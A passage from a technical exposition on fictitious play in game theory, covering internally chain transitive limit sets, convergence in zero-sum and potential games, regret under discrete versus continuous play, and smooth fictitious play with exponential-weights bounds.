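Over any fixed length of time, a bounded perturbed solution eventually stays as close as desired to some exact solution. To prove this, Benaïm and colleagues take stretches of the path that start later and later. Their speeds share a common bound, so some sequence of these stretches converges to a limiting path. As in the proof that solutions exist, convexity and the closed graph ensure that this path is an exact solution of the inclusion.

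The two players who never coordinate in the game with payoffs of 1 and $\sqrt2$ show why convexity matters. They keep switching between (L, R) and (R, L), and from stage 1,000 onwards their frequencies of L are within 0.001 of the equilibrium values 0.414 and 0.586. In logarithmic time the switches become more and more frequent, and the limiting path is the solution that stays at the mixed equilibrium forever. A continuous-time player could not stay there by playing a pure action, so the limit satisfies the inclusion only because mixtures are allowed. The path of beliefs does not show which pairs of actions were played, so it does not determine the players' payoffs.

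Over any fixed length of time, the discrete path eventually stays close to a solution. Small errors can still move it from one solution to another, so its long-run behaviour may combine pieces of many solutions. Its limit set, the set of points that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to, must therefore be one in which any two points can be joined by arbitrarily long pieces of solutions that stay in the set, with arbitrarily small jumps between the pieces.

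The precise condition is internal chain transitivity, which Charles Conley introduced in the 1970s for ordinary dynamical systems. A compact set is internally chain transitive if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ and every time $T>0$, any two of its points $x$ and $y$ can be approximately joined by finitely many pieces of exact solutions. Each piece stays inside the set and lasts longer than $T$. The first piece starts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, each later piece starts within $\varepsilon$ of the end of the previous one, and the last piece ends within $\varepsilon$ of $y$.

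The limit-set theorem of Benaïm and colleagues states that the limit set of every bounded perturbed solution is internally chain transitive. The path comes close to any two points $x$ and $y$ of this set infinitely often, so it has late stretches that lead from near $x$ to near $y$. If we cut such a stretch into pieces longer than $T$, each piece lies close to an exact solution, and the small mismatches at the cuts are the jumps in the chain.

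A single equilibrium and a closed cycle are both internally chain transitive. For Shapley's game with payoffs of 1 and 0, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk report that the only such sets are the equilibrium and a hexagon around it. Discrete beliefs must therefore either converge to the equilibrium or approach the hexagon.

Suppose instead that a point on a line moves with velocity $1-x$ when $x$ is positive and $-x$ when $x$ is negative, and can have any velocity between 0 and 1 at zero. Every solution converges to 0 or 1. Solutions can leave 0 and travel to 1, but they cannot come back, so the interval from 0 to 1 is not internally chain transitive and a perturbed solution cannot keep wandering over it.

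Goebel and Teel (2026), in *Chain transitivity in generalized hybrid dynamics*, prove a version of the theorem for hybrid systems, in which periods of continuous motion alternate with sudden jumps.

### Zero-sum games

For zero-sum games, a small part of the theorem is enough. Internally chain transitive sets are invariant, which means that each of their points lies on a solution that stays in the set for all past and future time. The duality gap along a solution shrinks by the factor $e^{-s}$ in $s$ units of logarithmic time. Let $W$ be the largest duality gap of any pair of mixed actions. For any point of an invariant set and any $s$, a solution inside the set reaches the point after travelling for time $s$, so the gap there is at most $e^{-s}W$. The gap is therefore zero, and the point is a pair of optimal mixed actions.

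It follows that the limit set of the discrete beliefs contains only solutions of the game, so the beliefs converge to the set of solutions. Robinson proved this in 1951 with a long argument that relied on the number of actions being finite. The new proof also works for games in which each player chooses from a compact convex set and the payoff is continuous, concave in the row player's choice and convex in the column player's.

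Sorin gives another version of the argument, which uses the fact that the solutions of the game form a global attractor. This is a compact invariant set that all paths approach uniformly, meaning that they all come within a given distance of it by the same time, wherever they start. In the game with payoffs 2, 0, 0 and 1, the gap is never above 2, so every continuous path brings it below 0.002 within seven units of time. After many stages, discrete beliefs stay close to some continuous path for the next seven units, so their gap is also small at the end of that time. Over those seven units, the number of stages grows by a factor of about 1,100.

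The argument applies from some sufficiently late time but gives no bound on that time, so rates of convergence need separate proofs. It also works for steps that don't shrink to zero. For any chosen distance, the process ends up within that distance of the attractor if the steps stay small enough.

Convergence to the set of solutions does not mean convergence to one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games such as this one, with the payments to the row player:

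| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The value is 1/4. The column player's only optimal choice is Column 3, while the row player can use Row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. When the row player's frequency of Row 1 is inside this range and Row 2 is ahead in cumulative payoff, the column player chooses Column 3, which pays both rows the same and so leaves Row 2 ahead. The row player keeps choosing Row 2 until the frequency of Row 1 drops below 1/4. The column player then switches to Column 1, which eventually puts Row 1 ahead and raises the frequency of Row 1 again.

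If the players open with Row 1 and Column 1 and stay where they are when indifferent, the frequency of Row 1 is 0.18 after 17 stages, 0.77 after 61 and 0.24 after 193. The frequency of Column 3 tends to 1, so the beliefs approach the set of solutions, but they move back and forth along it forever. In the long run, each sweep in one direction takes about twice as many stages as all the play before it, so the total number of stages triples and logarithmic time advances by about 1.1. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this back-and-forth movement when a player's set of equilibrium mixtures has positive measure (a positive length, in this example), every mixture in it uses all the player's actions, and the player's frequencies start outside it.

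### Potential games

In a potential game, one may assume that the players share a common payoff $F$, since best replies depend only on how payoffs change when a player changes action alone. For two players with frequencies $x$ and $y$ who are heading for the best replies $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the payoff $F(x,y)$ changes at the rate

$$\big[F(\alpha,y)-F(x,y)\big]+\big[F(x,\beta)-F(x,y)\big].$$

Both brackets are nonnegative because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are best replies, and the brackets are both zero only at an equilibrium. So $F$ rises along every continuous path until the path reaches an equilibrium, and all continuous paths converge to the set of equilibria.

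The set of Nash equilibria is usually not a global attractor. In the coordination game that pays both players 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise, as in the game with payoffs of 1 and $\sqrt2$, a continuous path can stay at the mixed equilibrium for any length of time before it moves to a pure one. There is therefore no time by which every path has entered a given small neighbourhood of the equilibria for good. The global attractor consists of the three equilibria and the two line segments that join the mixed equilibrium to the pure ones. Identifying this attractor shows only that discrete beliefs approach these segments.

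Chain transitivity excludes the rest of the segments. A solution can move along a segment from the mixed equilibrium to a pure one but not back, and the same holds for a chain with small enough jumps. The only internally chain transitive sets are therefore the three equilibria, and discrete beliefs must converge to one of them. The theorem does not determine which one. The beliefs of two players who always mismatch converge to the mixed equilibrium, and those of almost all other pairs converge to a pure one.

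For potential games in general, Benaïm and colleagues use $-F$ as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every solution outside the set of equilibria. They also require the set of equilibrium payoffs, the values that $F$ takes at equilibria, to have empty interior, meaning that it contains no interval.

1. Take a point of the limit set where $F$ is highest, and call its value $u$. A solution through this point stays in the limit set, so $F$ cannot rise any further. The point must be an equilibrium.
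2. Choose a level slightly below $u$ that $F$ does not take at any equilibrium. A solution that starts at or above this level is strictly above it a moment later. After a fixed time it is above it by a definite margin, so sufficiently small jumps cannot bring it back down.
3. No chain can therefore lead from the highest point to a point below the level. Since chains connect all points of the limit set, no such point exists. The chosen level can be as close to $u$ as desired, so $F$ equals $u$ on the whole limit set, and every point in it is an equilibrium.

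If the equilibrium payoffs filled an interval, there would be no suitable level in step 2. Small jumps could then lower $F$ gradually from one equilibrium to the next, and a solution could raise it again through points that are not equilibria. This cannot happen in finite games. By Sard's theorem, the values of a smooth function at its critical points form a set of length zero, and applying this to $F$ on each face of the set of mixed actions shows that the equilibrium payoffs contain no interval. The proposition on potential games in Sorin's 2011 chapter has a misprint here: it assumes a "non empty interior", but the general result behind it requires an empty one.

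Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley had already proved convergence for finite games in 1996, without continuous time. In Sorin's account of their proof, the common payoff at the current beliefs changes from one stage to the next by at least

$$\frac{g_{n+1}}{n+1}-\frac{K}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $g_{n+1}$ is the sum of what the players expect to gain by moving from their past frequencies to best replies, and $K$ is a constant. The second term is the error from moving in discrete steps, and its total over all stages is finite. Since the payoff is bounded, the sum of $g_n/n$ must be finite too, so the beliefs are close to equilibrium at all but a vanishing share of stages. They cannot keep leaving, because late in the game a substantial departure takes a substantial share of all stages. The 2005 theorem extends the result to players who choose from any compact convex set, with payoffs that are smooth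 and concave in each player's own choice.

### When convergence in continuous time is not enough

It would be convenient if discrete beliefs always converged to equilibrium whenever all continuous solutions did. The limit-set theorem does not imply this, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show with a very simple game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |

The column player always receives 0, so is indifferent. The row player prefers T if there is any chance of R, and is indifferent otherwise. A pair of mixed actions is an equilibrium if the row player never uses B or the column player never uses R. Let $b$ and $r$ be the frequencies of B and R. Whenever $r$ is positive, the row player has to play T, so $b$ falls towards zero. All continuous solutions converge to the set of equilibria.

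Yet the triangle where $b+r\le1$ is internally chain transitive, including the points inside it that are not equilibria. From any point, the column player can play L until $r$ is almost zero, and a tiny jump then makes $r$ exactly zero. The row player is now indifferent and can play B until $b$ is as large as desired. The column player can then switch to R and the row player to T. The path passes through the inside of the triangle and can start again.

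Under exact fictitious play, the players cannot make the jump. Once the column player has chosen R, the frequency of R stays positive, so the row player never chooses B again and $b$ tends to zero. The discrete beliefs do converge in this game, but proving this requires a direct argument.

Players whose mistakes vanish over time can go round for ever. Suppose that after 1,000 stages each player has used each action half the time, and that play continues as follows:

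| Stages | Row player | Column player | $b$ at the end | $r$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 to 50,000 | T | L | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50,001 to 4,950,000 | B | L | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 4,950,001 to 9,900,000 | T | R | 0.495 | 0.50 |

The column player makes no mistakes, because every action is a best reply. The row player makes one only by choosing B while $r$ is at most 0.01, which lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.01 per stage. On the next round, the row player can wait until $r$ is below 0.001, and so on. The mistakes tend to zero, but the beliefs repeatedly return to near $b=r=1/2$, where the row player's past frequencies would earn 1/4 less than T. Proving convergence for such players therefore requires something stronger than the convergence of every exact solution, such as a Lyapunov function or a global attractor.

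Viossat and Zapechelnyuk studied a family of no-regret rules in which players choose only actions with positive regret, or a fixed action if no action has positive regret. The largest regret tends to zero, so these actions become nearly best replies and the beliefs follow the inclusion up to vanishing errors. They found that these rules do lead to equilibrium in the game above, but left open whether the rules always do so when all continuous solutions converge.

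The theorem can also be hard to apply because the continuous problem is less well understood than the discrete one. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk wrote in 2012 that in several classes of games, researchers had proved convergence for discrete play but not for every continuous solution. These include generic games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number. Swenson and colleagues nevertheless list these games as applications of the theorem, citing the 2005 paper by Ulrich Berger that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk considered insufficient.

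Researchers still treat the two versions separately in such games. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) studies players who judge an action by something other than its average payoff, such as its average over the worst outcomes. The best reply may then change several times as the belief moves in one direction, and there can be many equilibria. Discrete beliefs overshoot the points of indifference by less and less, but even a small overshoot can carry them across a boundary between starting points that lead to different equilibria. The paper proves convergence in two-by-two games separately for continuous and discrete play, assuming that the best replies change only finitely often. It also constructs a game in which one player has three actions and even continuous play fails to converge.

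## Why the approximation preserves beliefs but not payoffs, 2006

Benaïm and colleagues' 2005 limit-set theorem describes where beliefs end up. Regret also depends on the average payoff a player has received, which beliefs do not determine. Adding that payoff to the process breaks one of the theorem's conditions wherever two actions tie. Restoring the condition adds solutions in which the players' actions are correlated and regret never vanishes, and discrete play can converge to such a solution.

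### The average payoff as a state variable

Let $x_n$ and $y_n$ be the row and column players' frequencies of play after $n$ stages, and let $u_n$ be the row player's average payoff. The regret is

$$r_n=\max_i (Ay_n)_i-u_n .$$

The theorem's conclusions about beliefs carry over to the maximum, which is a continuous function of the column player's frequencies, but not to $u_n$, which depends on joint play.

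In 1997 Monderer and colleagues wrote that there were no formal results relating discrete and continuous fictitious play, though the paths seemed to behave alike. The 2005 theorem supplied such a result for beliefs. A year later, in the second part of their work, Benaïm and colleagues noted that anyone who studies regret cannot reduce the state of the process to the two players' frequencies but has to include the payoffs. This is easy to do, since the average payoff obeys the same kind of recursion as the frequencies:

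$$u_{n+1}-u_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\big[A_{i_{n+1}j_{n+1}}-u_n\big].$$

At each stage the triple $(x_n,y_n,u_n)$ therefore moves a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of the way towards a target, which consists of the row just played, the column just played and the payoff in that cell. Write $U(a,b)$ for the row player's expected payoff when the players independently use the mixed actions $a$ and $b$. If the row player follows fictitious play and the column player may do anything, the set of targets at belief $y$ is

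$$N(y)=\{(a,\,b,\,U(a,b)) : a \text{ a best reply to } y,\ b \text{ any mixed action}\}.$$

Benaïm and colleagues write down this set only for a smoothed best reply, which assigns exactly one mixture $a$ to each belief. The same recursion gives the set above for exact best replies. The 2006 paper does not examine that set, and the argument below about ties, correlation and the game with payoffs of 1 and $\sqrt2$ is a deduction from the recursion.

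Continuous fictitious play also moves towards targets in $N(y)$. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's definition, the frequencies of joint play always move towards the product of the two players' current mixtures, so the current payoff is $U(a,b)$. The proof that regret equals $C/t$ relies on this.

### Ties and convexity

The limit-set theorem requires the set of allowed velocities to be convex. When the row player has a single best reply $a$, $N(y)$ is convex, because only $b$ varies and $U(a,b)$ is linear in $b$. A smoothed reply keeps the set convex at every belief for the same reason.

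At a tie, both $a$ and $b$ can vary, and $U(a,b)$ is not linear in the two together. In the game with payoffs of 1 and $\sqrt2$, the row player receives 1 at (L, L), $\sqrt2$ at (R, R) and 0 when the actions differ. When the row player is indifferent, $N(y)$ contains the targets for (L, R) and (R, L), both with payoff 0. At the point halfway between them, each player uses L half the time and the row player still receives 0. But if the players mix half and half independently, they play (L, L) and (R, R) a quarter of the time each, and the row player earns $(1+\sqrt2)/4\approx0.604$, so the halfway point is not in $N(y)$.

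The same thing happens in every game at a tie between two rows, unless the tied rows pay the same in every column. Halfway between the targets for the cells $(i,j)$ and $(k,l)$, the payoff differs from what independent mixing would pay by

$$\tfrac14\big(A_{ij}+A_{kl}-A_{il}-A_{kj}\big),$$

and for some pair of columns this number is not zero.

A tie-breaking rule that gives the row player a single reply at every belief would make every set $N(y)$ convex, but it would violate the closed-graph condition. Closing the graph restores both replies at a tie, so $N(y)$ again contains both of their targets but not the points between them.

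The remaining option is to enlarge the set to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Sorin takes a convex hull in a general scheme for adaptive rules, over the expected increments that the opponent's different actions would produce. Applied to $N(y)$, the step has a simple interpretation. Every point of $N(y)$ is a mixture of targets for single cells, so the hull consists of all mixtures of such targets whose rows are best replies to $y$. In other words, the hull contains the marginals and the payoff of every joint distribution $z$ that uses only best-replying rows:

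$$\{(z^1,\,z^2,\,U(z))\},$$

where $z^1$ and $z^2$ are the marginals of $z$ and $U(z)$ is the average payoff under it. The original set allowed only those distributions in which the two players' actions are independent. After convexification, the actions may be correlated.

Discrete play satisfies this enlarged inclusion up to vanishing errors, since its target is a single cell at every stage. The limit-set theorem then applies to beliefs and payoffs together, but it describes solutions of the enlarged inclusion, which has more solutions than continuous fictitious play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk met the same obstacle in games with three or more players, where each player replies to the joint play of the others, and left open how discrete and continuous play are related in those games. In two-player games, the obstacle appears once the state includes payoffs.

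The approximation result needs convexity. When the sets are convex, a process with small constant steps stays close to the global attractor. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2012), in *Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory*, give the example of a population that plays matching pennies. If a share $\varepsilon$ switches to a best reply at each step, the population ends up within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium. If such a result also held for the original set $N(y)$, regret would vanish in discrete fictitious play, because regret decays at the rate $e^{-s}$ in logarithmic time $s$ along every solution with independent mixing, and so approaches zero uniformly over all paths. But regret does not vanish for the two players who never coordinate.

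### A constant solution with positive regret

Those two players choose (L, R) in a share of stages that tends to 0.414 and (R, L) in the remaining 0.586, so their frequencies tend to the mixed equilibrium. Both players are indifferent at these beliefs, so the enlarged inclusion allows every joint distribution there. Several distributions have exactly these marginals:

| Joint play | (L, L) | (L, R) | (R, L) | (R, R) | Row player's payoff | Row player's regret |
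|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete players who always miss each other | 0 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0 | 0 | 0.586 |
| Independent mixing | 0.243 | 0.172 | 0.343 | 0.243 | 0.586 | 0 |
| As much matching as the marginals permit | 0.414 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.414 | 1 | −0.414 |

Each row of the table describes a constant solution of the enlarged inclusion. If the players' frequencies and average payoff start at the values in the row and play continues in the same proportions, those values don't change. Continuous fictitious play allows only independent mixing, so if beliefs stay at the equilibrium, an average payoff that starts below 0.586 rises towards 0.586 and the regret tends to zero.

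Discrete play converges to the solution in the first row. In the 100 stages after stage 1,000, the players choose (L, R) 42 times and (R, L) 58 times. These stages take less than a tenth of a unit of logarithmic time, and the beliefs hardly move. In the limit, the alternation becomes a correlated mixture of (L, R) and (R, L), rather than a mixture in which each player randomises separately.

In this game, the average payoff can be anything from 0 to 1 while beliefs stay at the mixed equilibrium. If a player's regret vanishes, however, their average payoff approaches the payoff they expect given their beliefs. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this to show that when both players follow no-regret rules and their beliefs converge to the set of equilibria, their average payoffs converge to the set of equilibrium payoffs.

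The enlarged inclusion also contains solutions that discrete fictitious play can never approach. In the last row of the table, the row player's regret is −0.414, but a discrete fictitious player's regret is never below zero. The limit-set theorem narrows down where discrete play may end, but determining the actual endpoint requires further arguments.

### How correlation becomes regret

The proof of the $C/t$ formula shows how much regret correlation creates. On the logarithmic clock, let $w$ be the row player's regret along a solution of the enlarged inclusion, and let $z$ be the joint distribution in use. The average payoff changes at the rate $U(z)-u$. By the envelope argument, the payoff of the best row changes at the rate $U(z^1,z^2)-\max_i(Ay)_i$, because at almost every moment all tied rows in use earn the same against the column player's current mixture. Subtracting gives

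$$\dot w=-w+c,\qquad c=U(z^1,z^2)-U(z).$$

The term $c$ is the cost of correlation: what the row player would earn if both players kept their marginals but acted independently, minus what the row player does earn. With independent mixing $c$ is zero, and the equation reduces to $\dot w=-w$, which is the $C/t$ formula. In ordinary time the solution is

$$r(t)=\frac1t\Big[C+\int_1^t c(\tau)\,d\tau\Big],$$

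so the long-run regret is the average cost of correlation. For the players who always miss each other, $c$ is 0.586 at every moment.

Although the players choose separately, their actions become correlated over short runs of stages. At any single stage each player has a definite action, so there is nothing to correlate. But both respond to the same record of play, and near a tie each new stage is enough to change their replies, so they switch actions in a coordinated pattern. The proof by Benaïm and colleagues for a smoothed reply relies on the player's random draw being independent of the opponent's choice, given the past. The opponent also has no pattern to exploit across neighbouring stages, because the probabilities in a smoothed reply barely change from one stage to the next.

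### The size of the error

Adding up the errors gives the same number without any differential inclusion. If players revise their actions every $h$ units of time and hold them fixed in between, a player's total regret is the regret from the opening plus the switching losses, as in the identity for discrete play. That identity is essentially the inequality Monderer and colleagues use to bound regret, and the estimate in terms of $h$ extends it.

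Suppose that at the start of a step the action in use leads another by $g$, and that during the step the other action pays more by $\Delta$ per unit of time. With two actions, the switching loss is

$$\max(0,\ h\Delta-g).$$

In each step, a player loses nothing when far ahead of a tie, but loses an amount of order $h$ when the lead is much smaller than $h\Delta$. There are $T/h$ steps by time $T$, so if a fixed share of them have a loss of order $h$, the total loss is proportional to $T$ however small $h$ is.

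In the game with payoffs of 1 and $\sqrt2$, suppose that the players open with (L, R) for one unit of time and then revise every $h$ units. By time 100 the results are as follows:

| Step $h$ | Steps by time 100 | Error in the row player's frequency of L | Row player's total regret | Total regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0058 | 59.4 | 0.594 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 58.6 | 0.0586 |
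| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 58.58 | 0.0059 |
| Continuous play at the mixed equilibrium | | 0 | 1.41 | |

The error in the beliefs shrinks as the step size does, but the total regret does not approach the continuous value of 1.41. Each overshoot pushes the frequencies past the point of indifference and a later one brings them back, so the errors in the beliefs cancel. Switching losses are never negative, so they cannot cancel.

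In ordinary discrete fictitious play, the steps become finer in this sense as play continues, because stage $n$ is only a fraction $1/n$ of the time so far. Waiting longer therefore has the same effect as choosing a smaller $h$, and for the same reason it does not help.

The cause is the kink in the maximum function. Total regret compares the growth of $M=\max_i S_i$ with the player's earnings. The player's action gives the slope of $M$ at the start of the step, so each loss is the error of extending $M$ along a straight line. For a smooth function, this error is at most a constant times $h^2$, and $T/h$ steps add up to something proportional to $hT$, which a small step makes negligible. The maximum of two cumulative payoffs is

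$$\max(S_1,S_2)=\tfrac12(S_1+S_2)+\tfrac12|S_1-S_2|,$$

and the absolute value has a corner where the two are equal. A straight line through a corner is wrong by an amount of order $h$, not $h^2$. In continuous time the corner does no harm, because the player changes action at the corner itself.

Losses of order $h$ add up to a substantial loss only if almost every step starts near a tie. A payoff sequence that alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) at fixed times crosses the tie once per unit of time, however often the player revises, so the player loses only $h/2$ per unit. But an opponent who chooses a new action at every revision can force a crossing at a fixed share of the steps.

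### Rounding off the kink

If the kink is responsible, a player who rounds it off should do better, but only if the rounded part is wide compared with the step taken in a single stage. *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play* (Faure and Benaïm, 2011) provides a test. Drew Fudenberg and Satoru Takahashi had asked Faure and Benaïm whether a player can let the smoothing disappear over time and still have vanishing regret. They study smoothed replies, such as choosing action $i$ at stage $n+1$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta_n v_i}$, where $v_i$ is the expected payoff of $i$. As $\beta_n$ grows, this rule approaches exact fictitious play. Their state consists of both players' frequencies and the average payoff.

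In their example, a player earns 1 for matching the opponent's coin and 0 otherwise, while the opponent alternates between heads and tails. The player starts with a belief of 1/3 heads and 2/3 tails, which counts as one stage of experience. As with the alternating payoff sequence, an exact fictitious player always picks the wrong side, and the regret tends to 1/2. With $\beta_n=n$, the probability of a correct guess tends to $1/(1+e^{1/3})\approx0.417$ when the opponent shows heads and to $1/(1+e^{2/3})\approx0.339$ when the opponent shows tails. The player's average payoff therefore tends to 0.378, and the regret tends to 0.122. Faure and Benaïm prove that if $\beta_n$ grows no faster than $n^\nu$ for some $\nu<1$, the regret vanishes against every opponent.

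The size of the error explains the boundary between these cases. As a function of cumulative payoffs, the smoothed maximum has curvature of order $\beta_n/n$, and one stage changes the cumulative payoffs by order 1, so the loss per stage is of order $\beta_n/n$. This tends to zero when $\beta_n=n^\nu$ with $\nu<1$ but stays constant when $\beta_n=n$, because a single stage is then always enough to move the cumulative payoffs across the rounded part of the smoothed maximum.

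### Where discrete regret does vanish

In Shapley's game, two fictitious players never choose the same action, so their joint play is far from independent, but their regret still vanishes. The correlation builds up over long periods in which their beliefs also change. Each cell of the cycle lasts about 0.94 units on the logarithmic clock, and each player uses one pure action throughout. The cost $c$ is zero whenever the row player keeps to a single action, whatever the column player does, so it could be positive only at the switches, which take up a vanishing share of the time.

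Foster and Young's squabbling academics differ on this point because they swap versions at every stage. Mixing independently over the two versions would give the row group a payoff of 15 instead of 6, so a regret of 9 remains.

Frequent switching causes no regret if the player's actions are uncorrelated with the payoff vectors. Suppose the payoffs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. A player who changes action at each tie uses each action equally often against each payoff vector, so actions and payoff vectors are independent and the player has no regret. A player who repeats the last action at each tie also uses both actions half the time, but after the first stage always plays the one with payoff 0. That player's regret tends to 1/2. Monderer and colleagues remark that a discrete process whose switches all fall on ties has an exact continuous counterpart. The first player's process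 is an example, but the second player switches one stage after each tie, when the other action is already ahead.

Zero-sum games also protect two fictitious players, because the column player gains whatever the row player loses through correlation. In matching pennies, where the column player pays the row player 1 for a match and nothing otherwise, suppose the players always mismatch and use each side half the time. The row player then has a regret of 1/2 and the column player one of −1/2, and this is a constant solution of the enlarged inclusion. Two discrete fictitious players cannot approach it, because neither can have negative regret. Their regrets add up to the duality gap, which tends to zero as the beliefs approach the set of solutions of the game, so each regret must vanish. Monderer and colleagues used this reasoning in 1997 to prove that the average payoff converges to the value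 of the game. A column player who does not follow the rule can have negative regret. In the example by Faure and Benaïm, an opponent who alternates between heads and tails leads an exact fictitious player to the constant solution above.

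## Discrete-time rules that are Hannan consistent, 1995 to 2018

A player in discrete time can avoid lasting regret by adding a little randomness to fictitious play. The player can smooth the best reply, reply to a random sample of past stages, or choose at random among the actions that would have earned more so far than the player's actual choices.

### Smooth fictitious play

In 1995 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine analysed a rule that they called cautious fictitious play, now better known as smooth fictitious play. The player adds a small bonus for mixing to the expected payoff. If $U(x,y)$ is the expected payoff of the mixed action $x$ against the belief $y$, the player chooses the $x$ that maximises

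$$U(x,y)+\varepsilon\rho(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number and $\rho$ is a smooth function that rewards mixtures. Each belief then has exactly one best $x$, and this reply changes continuously with the belief. The usual choice for $\rho$ is the entropy $-\sum_i x_i\ln x_i$, which is zero for a pure action and reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ when a player with $K$ actions uses them all equally. It leads to the logit reply:

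$$b_i(y)=\frac{e^{(Ay)_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_k e^{(Ay)_k/\varepsilon}} .$$

In the game with payoffs 2, 0, 0 and 1, an exact best reply jumps from Bottom to Top when the believed probability of Left rises above 1/3. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the logit reply puts probability 0.27 on Top at a belief of 0.30, 0.50 at 1/3, 0.88 at 0.40 and 0.99 at 0.50.

In another interpretation, the player does not randomise deliberately but chooses an exact best reply to payoffs that small random shocks change at every stage. Benaïm and colleagues cite a theorem by Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm that, under mild conditions on the shocks, this amounts to smooth fictitious play for some function $\rho$. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that smooth fictitious play is called "follow the regularised leader" in machine learning.

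Fudenberg and Levine proved that a player can keep long-run regret below any chosen positive level, against every opponent and with probability one, by making $\varepsilon$ small enough. This is slightly weaker than Hannan consistency, because some regret may remain when $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

### The proof by stochastic approximation

The 2006 proof by Benaïm and colleagues tracks the two players' frequencies together with the row player's average payoff $u$. At belief $y$, the process moves towards a target $(b(y),\beta,U(b(y),\beta))$, where $\beta$ can be any mixture the column player uses. The set of these targets is convex because $b(y)$ is a single mixture. With exact best replies, the set of targets need not be convex at a tie.

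Let $V_\varepsilon(y)$ be the highest value of $U(x,y)+\varepsilon\rho(x)$ over all mixtures $x$, and let $w=V_\varepsilon(y)-u$. This is the regret with the bonus included. On the logarithmic clock, $y$ moves with velocity $\beta-y$ and $u$ with velocity $U(b(y),\beta)-u$. Since $b(y)$ is already the best mixture, a small change in it has no first-order effect on $V_\varepsilon$, so $V_\varepsilon$ changes only through the belief, at the rate $U(b(y),\beta)-U(b(y),y)$. Therefore

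$$\dot w=\big[U(b(y),\beta)-U(b(y),y)\big]-\big[U(b(y),\beta)-u\big]=u-U(b(y),y).$$

The column player's mixture $\beta$ cancels, so the result holds against every opponent. Since $U(b(y),y)=V_\varepsilon(y)-\varepsilon\rho(b(y))$, and Benaïm and colleagues scale $\rho$ so that it never exceeds 1,

$$\dot w=-w+\varepsilon\rho(b(y))\le -w+\varepsilon ,$$

and $w$ is at most $\varepsilon+Ce^{-s}$ at logarithmic time $s$, for some constant $C$. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the decay of continuous fictitious play. With the unscaled entropy, $\varepsilon\ln K$ takes the place of $\varepsilon$. The entropy bonus is never negative, so the regret is at most $w$, and in the long run it is at most $\varepsilon\ln K$.

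In discrete time, the player draws one action at each stage from the probabilities $b(y_n)$. The player's draw and the opponent's choice are independent given the past, so the expected payoff is $U(b(y_n),\beta_n)$, and the process moves on average towards a target in the convex set. The noise has mean zero and fades as the steps shrink. All continuous solutions approach the set where $w\le\varepsilon$ at the same exponential rate, so the limit-set theorem implies that the discrete process converges to this set.

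An opponent who knows the player's probabilities, but not the draws, can still cause a little regret. In the game with payoffs 2, 0, 0 and 1 and with $\varepsilon=0.1$, suppose the column player chooses Right whenever the probability of Top is above 1/3 and Left whenever it is below. The frequency of Left settles near 0.310, where the logit reply uses Top with probability 1/3. The row player then averages 2/3, while Bottom would have averaged 0.690, so the regret is 0.023, below the bound $\varepsilon\ln 2 \approx 0.069$. With exact fictitious play, an opponent who predicts every move keeps the regret above 2/3.

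### What discrete stages cost

Exponential weights is a smoothed rule that chooses action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S_i}$, where $S_i$ is the cumulative payoff and $\eta$ is the learning rate. After $n$ stages it matches the logit reply with $\varepsilon=1/(\eta n)$. Sorin (2009), in *Exponential weight algorithm in continuous time*, defined the continuous version of this rule and deduced guarantees for the discrete rule from it. For $K$ actions, $T$ stages and payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected total regret satisfies

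$$\text{total regret}\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The proof uses the smoothed maximum from Ying's continuous-time argument, with $\eta$ in place of $\beta$:

$$\Phi=\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i e^{\eta S_i},$$

This is never more than $(\ln K)/\eta$ above the highest $S_i$, an inequality that *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) uses in a continuous model. In continuous time $\Phi$ grows exactly as fast as the player's expected total, but in a discrete stage with payoffs $u_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ it grows by

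$$\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{\eta u_i}\le\sum_i p_i u_i+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

This inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. The excess arises because $\Phi$ is curved. For small $\eta$, the excess is about $\eta/2$ times the variance of the payoffs under $p$, and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4.

Over $T$ stages, $\Phi$ therefore grows by at most the player's expected total plus $\eta T/8$. It starts at $(\ln K)/\eta$ and ends no lower than the total of the best fixed action, so that total exceeds the player's expected total by at most $(\ln K)/\eta + \eta T/8$. Kwon and Mertikopoulos split this bound into the continuous-time bound, $(\ln K)/\eta$, and the discretisation error, $\eta T/8$.

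The table applies the bound to two actions and 10,000 stages. The last two columns give the actual expected regret when the payoffs are (1, 0) at every stage, and when they follow the sequence on which fictitious play fails: (1/2, 0), then (0, 1) and (1, 0) in alternation.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Continuous-time bound $(\ln 2)/\eta$ | Discretisation error $\eta T/8$ | Sum | Regret with constant payoffs | Regret with alternating payoffs |
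|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693.1 | 1.3 | 694.4 | 693.4 | 1.5 |
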